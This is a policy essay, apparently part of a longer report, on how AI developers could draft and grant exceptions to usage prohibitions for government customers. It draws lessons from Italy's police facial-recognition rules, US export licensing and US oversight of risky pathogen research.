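Italy took up the offer. In March 2026 Italian police could still search only recorded footage, according to the Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights group. The government approved a first draft decree in June. The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, promised that police would use biometric data only in "exceptional" cases and with judicial authorisation (The Local's *Italy approves first rules on use of AI by police* (2026)). The rules took effect on 30 September, according to Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026).

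On paper, the conditions for real-time use are tight. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* describes the version that ministers approved in August. Only senior officers may apply, and a public prosecutor decides. The authorisation must define the area and specify the people sought. The police may compare faces only with a database built for that purpose. The authorisation lasts up to 15 days, and the prosecutor can extend it for another 15.

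Having prosecutors approve searches is a weak point. Italian prosecutors are independent of the government, but they direct criminal investigations, so the official who approves a search may want its results. A parliamentary committee had proposed the broader term "magistrate", according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Real-time facial recognition*.

Critics found a larger gap in the decree's deletion rule. Police who use the system without authorisation must delete everything they collected, except data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis", but the decree does not list those other bases. Italy's data protection authority had warned in July that such a vague exception would substantially weaken existing safeguards, and Il Sole 24 Ore found that the August text still did not define it. A vague exception like this can undermine carefully written authorisation rules, because police who break them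 might keep the data.

A second dispute was about stored data. The July draft let police collect biometric data on everyone passing through sensitive places, such as squares and stadiums, and keep it for seven days in case a crime was discovered. The government argued that collecting data and recognising people were separate stages, and that recognition would happen only after an offence. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, told Magenta that the decree risked allowing mass collection "contrary to the spirit of European legislation".

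His reference to the law's "spirit" matters because the government had a respectable argument based on its wording. The Act bans identification in real time, and a search made days later probably falls outside that definition. But a passer-by may care little whether the police match their face immediately or days later, and a prohibition defined by timing allows almost the same practice after a short wait. The government did make a partial concession by requiring a prosecutor's authorisation for searches of recorded footage too.

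An exception can also legalise a practice that regulators had stopped. Police used facial recognition at Rome's Olimpico stadium until 2025, when the data protection authority challenged it and the interior ministry suspended it. IrpiMedia, an Italian investigative outlet, wrote that the August decree could supply the legal basis the system had lacked.

Other criticism concerns the Act itself. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog argues that the word "targeted" is so vague that police could identify people who are not suspects in any investigation. The Act also excludes national security entirely, so uses for that purpose are not bound by the careful limits on its other exceptions. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* describes an investigation that traced the loopholes to a campaign by several governments, led by France, and warns that the loopholes could allow biometric surveillance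 of political protests.

More governments are moving to let police use AI for real-time surveillance. In July 2026 a committee of the German parliament approved a bill that would give the federal police this power, according to The Munich Eye's *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation*. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the EU's rights agency is monitoring the spread of live facial recognition. Italian police gained the power to use it only on 30 September, so it is too early to judge whether prosecutors refuse weak requests.

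### Two definitions of mass surveillance

The Italian arguments turned on the meaning of a few words, and the AI Act defines its terms much more closely than most contracts do. "Mass surveillance" is a common phrase in agreements between developers and governments, and it is a good one to test. A loose clause might read:

> The customer may not use the model for mass surveillance.

A tighter one might read:

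> The customer may not use the model to search data about people in order to identify, track or profile anyone unless a court, or another body independent of the customer, has individually approved that person as a target. This prohibition covers live, stored and purchased data, but not statistics that cannot be used to single anyone out.

The table applies both clauses to three invented requests.

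| Request | Loose clause | Tight clause |
|---|---|---|
| A transport ministry wants hourly counts of passengers at each station, with no data on individuals | Unclear, since it monitors people on a large scale | Not prohibited |
| An intelligence agency wants to search location data it has bought on two million phones and list everyone who attended a protest | Unclear, since the agency can argue that buying data is lawful and is not surveillance | Prohibited |
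| After a bombing, police with a judge's approval want to find one unidentified suspect in a day of station footage | Unclear, since there is one target but 200,000 faces | Not prohibited, if a photograph is enough to specify a target |

The loose clause does not settle any of the three. A panel would have to decide what the prohibition means each time before considering an exception, and an important customer would probably get a more lenient interpretation. Each approval would also change what the rule means. If the panel lets the agency search the phone data, nobody can tell whether it granted an exception or decided that such searches were never mass surveillance, and the next agency will claim the latter.

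The tight clause settles the first two requests but not the third, because the police do not know the suspect's name. The drafters need to add that an image can specify a target. They should also require the police to delete the data on everyone else in the footage, or the search will leave a record of 200,000 people. Testing the clause on sample requests before signing is an easy way to find such gaps.

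Tight wording also has drawbacks. An agency could work around it by using other software to pick out the protesters and then asking the model only to summarise their files. The clause above would arguably prohibit that as profiling, but a determined lawyer would dispute it. The clause also omits the word "mass", because an agency could easily evade any numerical threshold by splitting a search into batches. It therefore restricts some small searches that few people would call mass surveillance, and routine police work might need an exception.

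Anthropic's published policy contains both styles. Its rule on tracking people names the kinds of data it covers and includes "analysis of previously collected data", which would rule out the Italian approach of storing data first and searching it later. Another line in the same section forbids using Claude in police work that impairs anyone's liberty or rights, but every lawful arrest impairs someone's liberty. A developer cannot sensibly grant exceptions to a rule like that until it has decided what the rule prohibits.

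### How many prohibitions should be absolute

Absolute prohibitions are easier to maintain under pressure. If nobody at the company has authority to grant an exception, a minister gains little by calling the chief executive. Staff also do not have to judge a secret operation on partial information.

These prohibitions may be less durable than they seem, however. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions for intelligence agencies kept the restriction on malicious cyber operations, but the Pentagon policy that the California court described permitted offensive cyber operations. The two may be consistent if Anthropic doesn't consider authorised military operations "malicious", but then the restriction was always narrower than many readers would have assumed. A company can also rewrite its own policy far more easily than the EU can amend a statute.

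Prohibitions that allow exceptions produce fewer wrong refusals. A flat ban on police facial recognition would block the search for a kidnapped child as well as the monitoring of a protest, and a developer that refuses the first will find it harder to defend refusing the second. But exceptions work only if the developer has reviewers who can tell the two apart and some way to learn what happened afterwards. If it has neither, a prohibition with exceptions gives the customer most of what an "any lawful use" clause would.

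A short list of tightly drafted absolute prohibitions is better than a long one. A developer that calls all its rules absolute will have to retreat from some of them in its first serious negotiation, as Anthropic did, and the customer will then doubt the rest. The list should cover uses where one wrong approval could cause mass death, and uses that turn the model against the people the customer governs without an independent body's approval. Most other prohibitions can have exceptions if the developer can check who is asking and what they plan to do.

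## Taking and checking applications: lessons from export licensing

Tens of thousands of times a year, US export licensing offices check who wants a dangerous item and why. The State Department licenses weapons and military services under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses "dual-use" items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These items, such as advanced chips and radars, have both civilian and military uses.

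Under both systems, the applicant is usually the company that wants to make the sale, so the licensing office learns about the foreign customer largely from a party with a financial interest in approval. A developer can take requests directly from the state customer, but having its own sales team prepare the paperwork would recreate the problem.

### Working out which rules apply

An exporter first classifies its product by finding it on the State Department's munitions list or the Commerce Department's control list. A company that cannot tell which list applies can ask the State Department for a ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also classifies products on request, and its procedural rules, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, give it 14 days to answer.

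In 2024 the weapons maker RTX agreed to a $200 million penalty to settle 750 alleged ITAR violations, some of which the State Department traced to products the company had misclassified. A licensing office may never see such a mistake, because an exporter that thinks it needs no licence does not apply for one. A police force could make the same mistake by deciding that its AI project is "data analysis" rather than surveillance. AI developers should therefore offer a quick ruling on whether a planned use needs an exception.

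Many exports never go through individual review. ITAR exempts some transfers to Canada, Britain and Australia, and a single long-term authorisation can replace separate licences for joint programmes such as the F-35 fighter. The EAR has standing "licence exceptions", for which the government publishes the conditions and the exporter decides whether it meets them.

These routes can account for most exports. A 2023 report by Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, found that nearly 98% of control-list items exported to China in 2020 went without a licence, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker*. Those exports could still be legal, because the rules did not require a licence for every listed item. An AI developer that reported only its case-by-case exceptions could likewise leave out most of what governments do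 under its carve-outs.

### How the State Department decides

An arms exporter registers with the State Department every year and files each application online. It needs a licence to send hardware abroad and a longer-term agreement to train foreign staff or share technical know-how.

State Department bureaus then consider whether the transfer fits US foreign policy. A Pentagon office may assess the technology and the security risk. Before deciding, the State Department may also check the end user, the person or body that will use the item. For some sales, it must notify Congress and wait for a review period to end.

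An application can be approved, approved with conditions, denied, or "returned without action", which means it has a problem that the exporter can fix. A licence generally lasts four years, or until the exporter has shipped the authorised amount. The exporter must keep its records for five years after the licence expires.

Export licensing officials return applications far more often than they deny them, at least for close allies. A State Department official said the department had approved about 82% of nearly 3,000 applications for South Korea over three years and denied three, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025). It returned almost all the others because they were incomplete or it needed more information. A developer should also return weak requests, so that a ministry can fix them without a public refusal. But it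 should count returns separately from refusals so that others can see how often it refuses.

### How Commerce decides

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days to check an export license application's classification and paperwork and either decide it or send it to other departments. The departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the legal basis.

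If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. A developer should also set deadlines, but it should not treat a missed one as consent, because a specialist who hasn't responded to a request for a surveillance tool may just be overworked.

When departments disagree, the case goes up a ladder:

1. The Operating Committee hears it. The chair, a Commerce civil servant, normally makes the decision.
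2. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a committee of political appointees, which votes.
3. The next appeal goes to a board chaired by the commerce secretary.
4. The last goes to the president.

Few applications are escalated. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, wrote in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that about 1% of applications traditionally reached the committee, and that 5% to 10% of its decisions went further. By those figures, one application in every 1,000 to 2,000 went beyond the committee. Kim also described a useful norm, which a developer's sales executives should follow too: a department that dislikes what the rules produce should try to change the rules rather than press for a decision that contradicts them.

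Before the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denies a licence, it writes to the applicant to explain its reasons, as far as security allows, and to list any changes that would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can appeal a final denial. If BIS approves, the licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and the exporter must pass the conditions on in writing. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day BIS issued it.

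For some exports, the foreign customer also signs a statement. Under BIS's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser Content Requirements*, the customer describes what it will do with the items, promises to report any material change, and acknowledges that lying can lead to a fine or prison. It must also disclose anything it does not know. Nobody may correct a signed statement; according to eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, an error requires a new one. This gives investigators a fixed text to compare with what happened.

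A signed statement cannot prove who the customer is. Cadence Design Systems, a US software company, supplied chip-design tools to a Chinese military university that was using the name "Central South CAD Center". In 2025, BIS fined Cadence $95 million after finding that it knew or had reason to know that violations would occur. Checks before shipment could catch some aliases, but BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists only 54 such checks in fiscal 2025, fewer than one for every 500 applications BIS handled.

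### What the figures can tell

The State Department authorised $226.8 billion of commercial arms exports in fiscal 2025, 13% more than the year before. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, taking an average of 62 days for each.

BIS's latest annual report gives no overall approval rate. In fiscal 2023, the bureau approved 85% of applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, and denied 2%, according to MarineLink. It presumably returned the remaining 13% or so.

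A high approval rate does not show whether an office is lenient. BIS argues that exporters read its published policies and mostly apply for licences they expect to get, but a lenient office would also approve most applications. Sampling the decisions is a better test. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) judged BIS's approval process adequate for China. Its auditors examined 76 of 17,801 approved licences and found none that broke the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

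That is reassuring, but 76 licences is a small sample. Even if the auditors chose them at random, a clean result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 4%, or roughly 700 bad approvals. The audit also tested whether officials followed the rules, while BIS's critics mostly object to the rules themselves.

### Huawei and the restricted list

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a security risk. Exporters need a licence to supply them, often for goods that anyone else could buy freely. For most listed organisations, licence applications face a "presumption of denial", but for some, BIS reviews applications case by case.

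Between 2018 and 2023, BIS and its partner departments considered 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese parties, according to BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024). They approved 2,641 of them, or 67%, but only 38% by value ($335 billion of $880 billion). Many of the approvals were for the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) accuses the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of routinely ignoring the security agencies and of leaving "presumption of denial" undefined. BIS replied that the Huawei restrictions were so broad that companies needed licences for office furniture and exercise equipment. It added that many licences are never fully used, and that without Huawei's listing the government would not have seen these sales.

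The defence explains much of the volume, but it does not show that officials had a clear standard. Kim, who otherwise defends the process, wrote that the rules for Huawei and SMIC "did not clearly delineate what should be approved or denied". Officials ended up arguing about policy one application at a time. The same would happen to a developer that allowed exceptions to a prohibition before setting criteria for approving them.

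The government has since changed its account of its own record. In its report for 2025, BIS accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, and says that BIS itself granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of that year. Then in January 2026 it moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reports that by November BIS was under scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite security concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

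A developer could loosen a prohibition in the same way, by keeping the published rule but quietly changing how it reviews requests. Congress now requires yearly reports on licence applications for some listed parties, but the reports are exempt from public disclosure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025).

### Too few people and too many databases

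The number of applications BIS processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, from 24,782 to 37,943. The division that reviews them had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). BIS's budget roughly doubled over the period GAO studied, although the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed Congress for underfunding the bureau. More than half of the new positions went to a different office, which works to secure technology supply chains. BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016.

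BIS processed applications in an unclassified system, other departments reviewed them in a classified one, and background reports on foreign companies were kept on a third site that few outside reviewers could open. Energy Department officials did not always know that a report existed. Some reviewers recommended denial just to trigger the dispute process, which let them see the rest of the information. A developer's reviewers could face a similar problem if part of a request is secret and only some of them have clearance.

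GAO also found that BIS had removed licence conditions without consulting the departments that proposed them. While looking up precedents for new applications, Pentagon officials happened to find seven licences where BIS had done this after the Operating Committee had agreed the conditions. BIS said it had ultimately imposed conditions on two of the seven, and that those it cut from the other five were repetitive or irrelevant. Even if so, a reviewer who accepts a risky request because of a condition needs to know if it is removed. An exception register should not let anyone change a condition without the approval of the reviewers who relied on it.

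BIS has also become slower, taking an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. A letter to the bureau's head, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), blames the loss of about 20% of the Commerce Department's staff and cites reports of routine applications held indefinitely, despite a 90-day limit. BIS points out that its average is well under 90 days and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work.

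An average processing time can be accurate even when some applicants wait much longer, because it leaves out applications that are still pending. Some companies surveyed by the US-China Business Council (2026) had licence applications pending for one to two years. The council represents businesses that want licences, so its members are not neutral, but a developer should still publish the age of its oldest open request alongside the average.

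### Promises from governments

When the end user is a state, a licensing office often has little to rely on beyond that state's promises. In February 2024 President Biden tried to make such promises more useful with National Security Memorandum 20 (NSM-20). It required countries receiving US-funded arms to give "credible and reliable written assurances" that they would use them in line with international humanitarian law and would not arbitrarily block US-backed humanitarian aid. Countries at war had 45 days to sign, and others had 180. If a country's assurances came into doubt, officials had to assess them and recommend a response, which could include suspending deliveries.

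The State Department reported to Congress that May on seven countries in armed conflict, including Israel, Ukraine and Nigeria. It accepted the assurances of all seven, so deliveries could continue. But it also said it was "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used US arms in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law or with best practice for protecting civilians. It added that Israel had not shared enough information to verify whether its forces had used US weapons in particular incidents.

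The finding was less contradictory than it sounds, because falling short of best practice is not necessarily illegal and many of the incidents happened before Israel signed its assurance in March. Still, the department accepted Israel's promise even though it could not properly check it and doubted Israel's past conduct.

The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025. The arms export statutes remained in force, but the extra assurances and reports had depended on a presidential order that a successor could cancel.

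Written assurances still have some value because they set a standard, attach an official's name to it and give the supplier grounds to act later. But a developer should not count an assurance as evidence that the customer will behave well. For each promise, the developer should ask in the application what record would show a breach and who outside the unit could see it.

### Checking the unit instead of the country

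The Leahy laws, named after Senator Patrick Leahy, are narrower. They bar US assistance to any foreign military or police unit if there is credible information that it has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture, rape or extrajudicial killing. Other units from the same country can still receive assistance. One law covers State Department assistance and another covers the Pentagon's.

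The partner government usually nominates a unit or individual for training or equipment. The US embassy searches its own files and public reports, and officials in Washington then check further sources before clearing or rejecting the candidate. A rejected unit can become eligible again if its government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice.

This works best when the US knows exactly who will receive the help. If it supplies ammunition to an entire army, it can only give the recipient government a list of barred units and rely on that government to keep the ammunition from them. The laws also generally do not cover weapons that a government buys with its own money. A unit that operates where no journalist or human rights group can go may appear to have a clean record because nobody has documented what it does.

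Politics can also interfere. Charles Blaha, who used to run the State Department office responsible for the vetting, has argued that the department gave Israeli units a special, more lenient process. The department denied this. In 2024 it said five Israeli units had committed gross violations before the war in Gaza, but it cut off none of them because it judged that Israel had dealt with the cases or was doing so.

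A developer can apply the same idea by approving a named unit rather than a ministry. Individual accounts make this easier than it is with ammunition, provided that someone controls who can log in. If a whole defence department shares a platform, the developer would again have to trust the customer to keep barred units out. The developer also has no embassies to ask, so its checks would depend heavily on court records, press reports and the work of human rights groups. These sources can reveal a unit's past abuses, but they cannot identify a unit with a clean record that is about to commit them.

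### A model application

The form below includes elements of the EAR customer statement and Leahy vetting. In the invented request, a national police force wants to use a model to break into servers run by a ransomware gang that has locked the files of 11 hospitals.

| Question | The police force's answer | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule blocks the use? | The ban on unauthorised access to computers | Whether the work really needs an exception, or only different safeguards |
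| Who will use the model? | The 14 named analysts of the ransomware unit | The unit's record, its parent body and any other names it uses |
| Who else will have access? | Three engineers at the integrator, the contractor that runs the system | Who owns the contractor and what its engineers can see |
| What exactly will the model do? | Write and test code to enter four listed servers and copy the decryption keys | Whether the task has a clear end |
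| What is the legal authority? | A judge's warrant for two servers; the other two are abroad and that country has not yet replied | The warrant itself, not a summary |
| Why won't a permitted use do? | Six weeks of work with permitted tools recovered no keys | The unit's notes on what it tried |
| Who could be harmed? | Owners of computers the gang has hijacked; patients whose stolen records are on them | Whether the plan limits what analysts open and copy |
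| How reliable is the model at this? | In 20 trials on copies of the servers it got in 17 times and damaged files once | The results, by repeating some trials |
| Who controls each step? | An analyst approves every command | Whether the system enforces this |
| How long, and with which model? | 60 days, with one specified version | Whether the trials used that version |
| What would reveal misuse? | Full logs, which the police inspectorate will read | Whether the inspectorate is independent of the unit and has agreed |
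| What does the applicant not know? | Whether the gang keeps other copies of the keys | Whether the plan still works if the answer is bad |
| Who signs? | The head of the unit and the ministry's chief lawyer, who promise a new statement if anything changes | Whether both have the authority to sign |

The reviewer should let the request go forward for the two servers covered by the warrant, but return the part about the foreign servers to the police until the other country answers. If the model damages files on one server in 20, as the trial results suggest, there is about a 10% chance that it will damage files on at least one of the two, and either might hold the only copy of a key. The police should explain how they would preserve the data before running the model.

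Some agencies will refuse to send such details to a company in writing. In that case, the developer can have a reviewer with security clearance read the sensitive answers at the agency's offices. If the agency will not show them to anyone who works for the developer, the developer has no basis for approving the exception.

### How many reviewers it takes

Every figure in this table is an assumption.

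| Step | Requests a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check on whether the use needs an exception | 120 | 3 | 360 |
| Full review | 80 | 40 | 3,200 |
| Extra work on disputed requests | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| Drafting and recording approvals | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Renewals and changes | 30 | 15 | 450 |
| **Total** | | | **5,010** |

If each reviewer has 1,500 working hours a year for this, the developer needs 3.3 full-time reviewers. Monitoring the approved uses would take additional people. The estimate depends most on how long a full review takes. If it takes 80 hours instead of 40, the developer needs 5.5 reviewers. The first check saves more time than it takes because it removes 40 requests that need no exception. Without it, the total would rise to 6,250 hours.

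The table allows about 38 hours for each new request, excluding renewals. On the same assumption about working hours, BIS's licensing division has fewer than nine hours per application. That figure excludes the time other departments spend, and many export applications are routine. Requests for exceptions would more often be unfamiliar, and Pentagon officials told GAO in 2026 that assessing whether to release sensitive technology is inherently slow, specialised work.

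A request that takes 40 hours of work can still wait months if only one reviewer has the right clearance or speaks the applicant's language. The developer should train a second reviewer for each of those roles before it starts accepting applications. Even a team of six would cost little compared with the value of a contract like Anthropic's with the Pentagon.

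## Choosing who decides: lessons from biological research committees

A few full-time reviewers can check applications for exceptions, but someone still has to decide whether to grant them. Export licensing spreads that decision across departments with different interests. An AI developer has only its own staff to decide, and it earns money when they approve an exception. US agencies that fund research on dangerous pathogens are in a similar position, because they choose which projects to support and also help decide which ones are too risky. They have been trying to make that arrangement work since 2012.

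### From dual-use research to a funding ban

Dual-use research is legitimate work that someone could also use to cause harm. US officials reserve the term "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) for life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, safety or national security, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). A study of how a virus escapes immunity, for example, could help both a vaccine designer and an attacker. A committee therefore cannot decide a case just by showing that the researcher is honest.

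The first federal policy, in 2012, followed a dispute over two bird flu studies and required agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions a role in oversight. Researchers had to flag work with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, a committee at their institution assessed the risk, and the funding agency approved a plan to reduce it.

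Also in 2014, the government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger traits. In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic and that scientists had made more transmissible or more harmful. HHS agencies, chiefly the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had to refer proposals for such research to a departmental review group before funding them.

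A policy issued in May 2024 merged the two systems and was due to take effect a year later. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied biosafety practitioners' views of the policy, write that the government "quickly rescinded" it. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy.

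The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, took more than 14 months to produce and replaces all four earlier policies. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven listed outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A new government-wide body reviews proposals that might fit this description to check whether they do.

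The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, but another passage gives them until January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the new requirements are in place.

| | 2014 DURC policy | 2017 HHS framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who flags a project | The researcher | The funding agency | The researcher, with checks by the institution and the funding agency |
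| Who reviews it | A committee at the researcher's institution | A group of HHS officials | A committee at the institution, then one government-wide body |
| Who decides | The funding agency | The funding agency, which can reject the group's advice | The funding agency, after the body's recommendation |
| What the public learns | Very little | Short descriptions of reviewed projects | A yearly report on recommendations |

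Under a footnote in the seemingly absolute 2026 ban, officials are to weigh a project's medical benefits against the possible harm. In practice, the review body can make exceptions by deciding that a project falls outside the definition. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". But some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). An AI developer would have the same problem if it called a prohibition absolute but let its panel decide what the words meant.

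### Four projects in seven years

The 2017 framework gave its review group eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The group could apply them only to proposals that a funding agency sent it.

Agencies sent the group very few proposals. It had received three by September 2022, all from a single NIH institute, and ASPR's *Research Reviews* puts the total at four for the life of the framework. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year involving the pathogens and toxins on the DURC list, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

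The two figures are not directly comparable, because most work with a listed pathogen does not make it more dangerous. The NIH institute also offered researchers the option of redesigning their projects to avoid the extra review. Some may have done so, which would be a success for the framework but would not appear in the count.

Still, nobody could be sure that agencies were referring the right projects. They had to refer research they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but HHS never defined the phrase. One expert told GAO that some people might read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". NIH officials called the criteria clear, yet the institute that made all the referrals had written its own guidance on applying them.

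The most disputed case involved coronavirus research that NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that in 2016 an informal committee of NIH scientists relied on assumptions instead of checking further when it considered whether the project needed stricter scrutiny. Its publisher, U.S. Right to Know, is a campaign group, but it based the account on released government emails. Reason (2025) adds that the HHS review group should have vetted the experiments after 2017 but never did. NIH has maintained that the experiments did not meet the framework's definition. Because NIH both funded the research and made that judgement, outsiders would have found even a correct decision hard to trust.

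Of the four projects the review group saw, three went ahead only after researchers had changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding. Reason also complains that the group allowed almost everything it saw, but the record is somewhat better than that. The group seems to have been fairly demanding about the projects that reached it, so the larger weakness was in how projects were referred to it.

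### Secret members and unexplained decisions

HHS did not publish the names or qualifications of the review group's members. The group's chair said secrecy protected members' privacy and the integrity of the process, and officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO acknowledged that the reviews were sensitive, but its auditors could not establish whether the group had the right expertise because HHS disclosed so little.

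HHS also did not explain how the group applied its criteria. It argued that publishing details before a funding decision could expose researchers' ideas and discourage frank criticism. Neither concern rules out publishing a short explanation after the decision. GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and disclose more about the group's membership and reasoning. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

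The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee of outside experts, similarly criticized NIH for referring few projects and the group for deliberating in secret, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*.

The new review body must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, although the policy does not specify who will see the names. The policy calls the body an "independent third-party" one, but the funding agencies set it up, government officials will sit on it alongside outside specialists, and it can only make recommendations. A developer could easily create a similar panel, calling it independent while choosing all its members and keeping the power to ignore it.

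### Exceptions to the 2014 pause

During the 2014 pause, the head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security", according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. The funder also decided which projects the pause covered. Minutes of NSABB (2014) describe a process that began with the NIH official managing the grant and then moved to an internal committee.

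NIH first identified 18 affected projects, according to ASPR. The final number was 21, and 10 of them later received exceptions, NIH's director told the New York Times in an interview summarised in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

An exception rate of nearly half could reflect either a sensible correction or special treatment. Officials had imposed the pause quickly, and it may have caught harmless or urgently needed work. But NIH had also chosen the projects, defined the scope of the pause and granted the exceptions, so the rate alone is not enough to show whether it was lenient.

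### Committees that exist on paper

Universities that receive NIH money for work with modified genetic material must have an institutional biosafety committee to review the work locally. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group campaigning against biological weapons, asked nearly 400 of these committees for their meeting minutes. It reported that some had not met for years and that others could not produce proper records. The survey is old and came from a critic of the system, but requesting minutes is a good way to test whether a committee is doing its job.

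NIH has since required institutions to post the minutes of every meeting held from June 2025 onward. In a draft policy, NIH (2026) proposes adding a standard template for minutes, a current list of members on each institution's website, and a written promise of compliance that NIH would have to approve every four years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents the changes as a way to strengthen the committees while removing red tape for low-risk research.

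Another weakness of local committees, which minutes will not fix, is that the experts' employer usually benefits if the grant goes through. This is true even though the 2026 policy requires each institution's committee for gain-of-function research to have at least five experts with no conflict of interest in the projects they review. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to include members of the local community.

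### The researchers' complaint

Many scientists think excessive caution is the bigger danger. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the 2026 restrictions could hamper outbreak response, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) made a similar argument about pandemic preparedness.

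Delay can also reduce the value of research. Two of the projects that the HHS group reviewed had passed scientific review in 2013, stopped under the 2014 pause, and did not get permission to continue until 2018. When the pause ended, some of the affected research was already out of date, according to Discover.

It is harder to say how much society lost. GAO interviewed eight experts on gain-of-function research, and seven said it had advanced scientific knowledge. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Most said they knew of no outbreak that the research had definitely caused, although one was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

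The longest delays occurred because officials stopped the research before designing the review process, both in 2014 and in 2025. An AI developer can avoid this by appointing its panel before a new prohibition takes effect. Otherwise, there may be nobody with authority to approve an urgent and reasonable request from a health agency.

### Designing a developer's panel

GAO judges oversight bodies by whether they can carry out reviews, have enough expertise, are independent of those they oversee, share key information and can enforce their decisions. The HHS group fell short mainly in carrying out reviews and sharing information. A developer's panel would struggle most to be independent.

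Neither the customer nor the sales team should control which requests reach the panel. The developer could require a referral whenever a state customer's contract mentions a prohibited activity or the customer asks for weaker safeguards, and let any employee refer a case. It should define these triggers by the effects the proposed use could have. NSABB's *Rapport original du National Science Advisory Board for Biodefence des Etats Unis* (2023, in English) similarly advises assessing pathogen experiments by what they could produce, whatever method the researcher uses.

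The panel should also check some of the cases that staff decided not to refer. The 2026 biology policy lets the review body audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous. This power is useful, but the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit none.

A developer should set a minimum number of files to recheck. In the earlier staffing estimate, staff decided at the first check that 40 requests a year needed no exception. If they got five of those wrong, a random sample of 10 would include at least one of the errors about 78% of the time. Rechecking the sample would take 30 hours, at three hours a file. Only monitoring can catch uses that nobody told the developer about.

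**Separation from sales.** White House guidance from 2017 suggested placing pathogen reviews in offices that do not report to the head of the unit proposing to fund the work. By the same logic, the panel should report to a committee of the developer's board, and the executive responsible for government contracts should not set its members' pay or choose its chair. This helps, but it does not make staff neutral, because employees who own shares in the company gain from a large government contract whichever department they work in.

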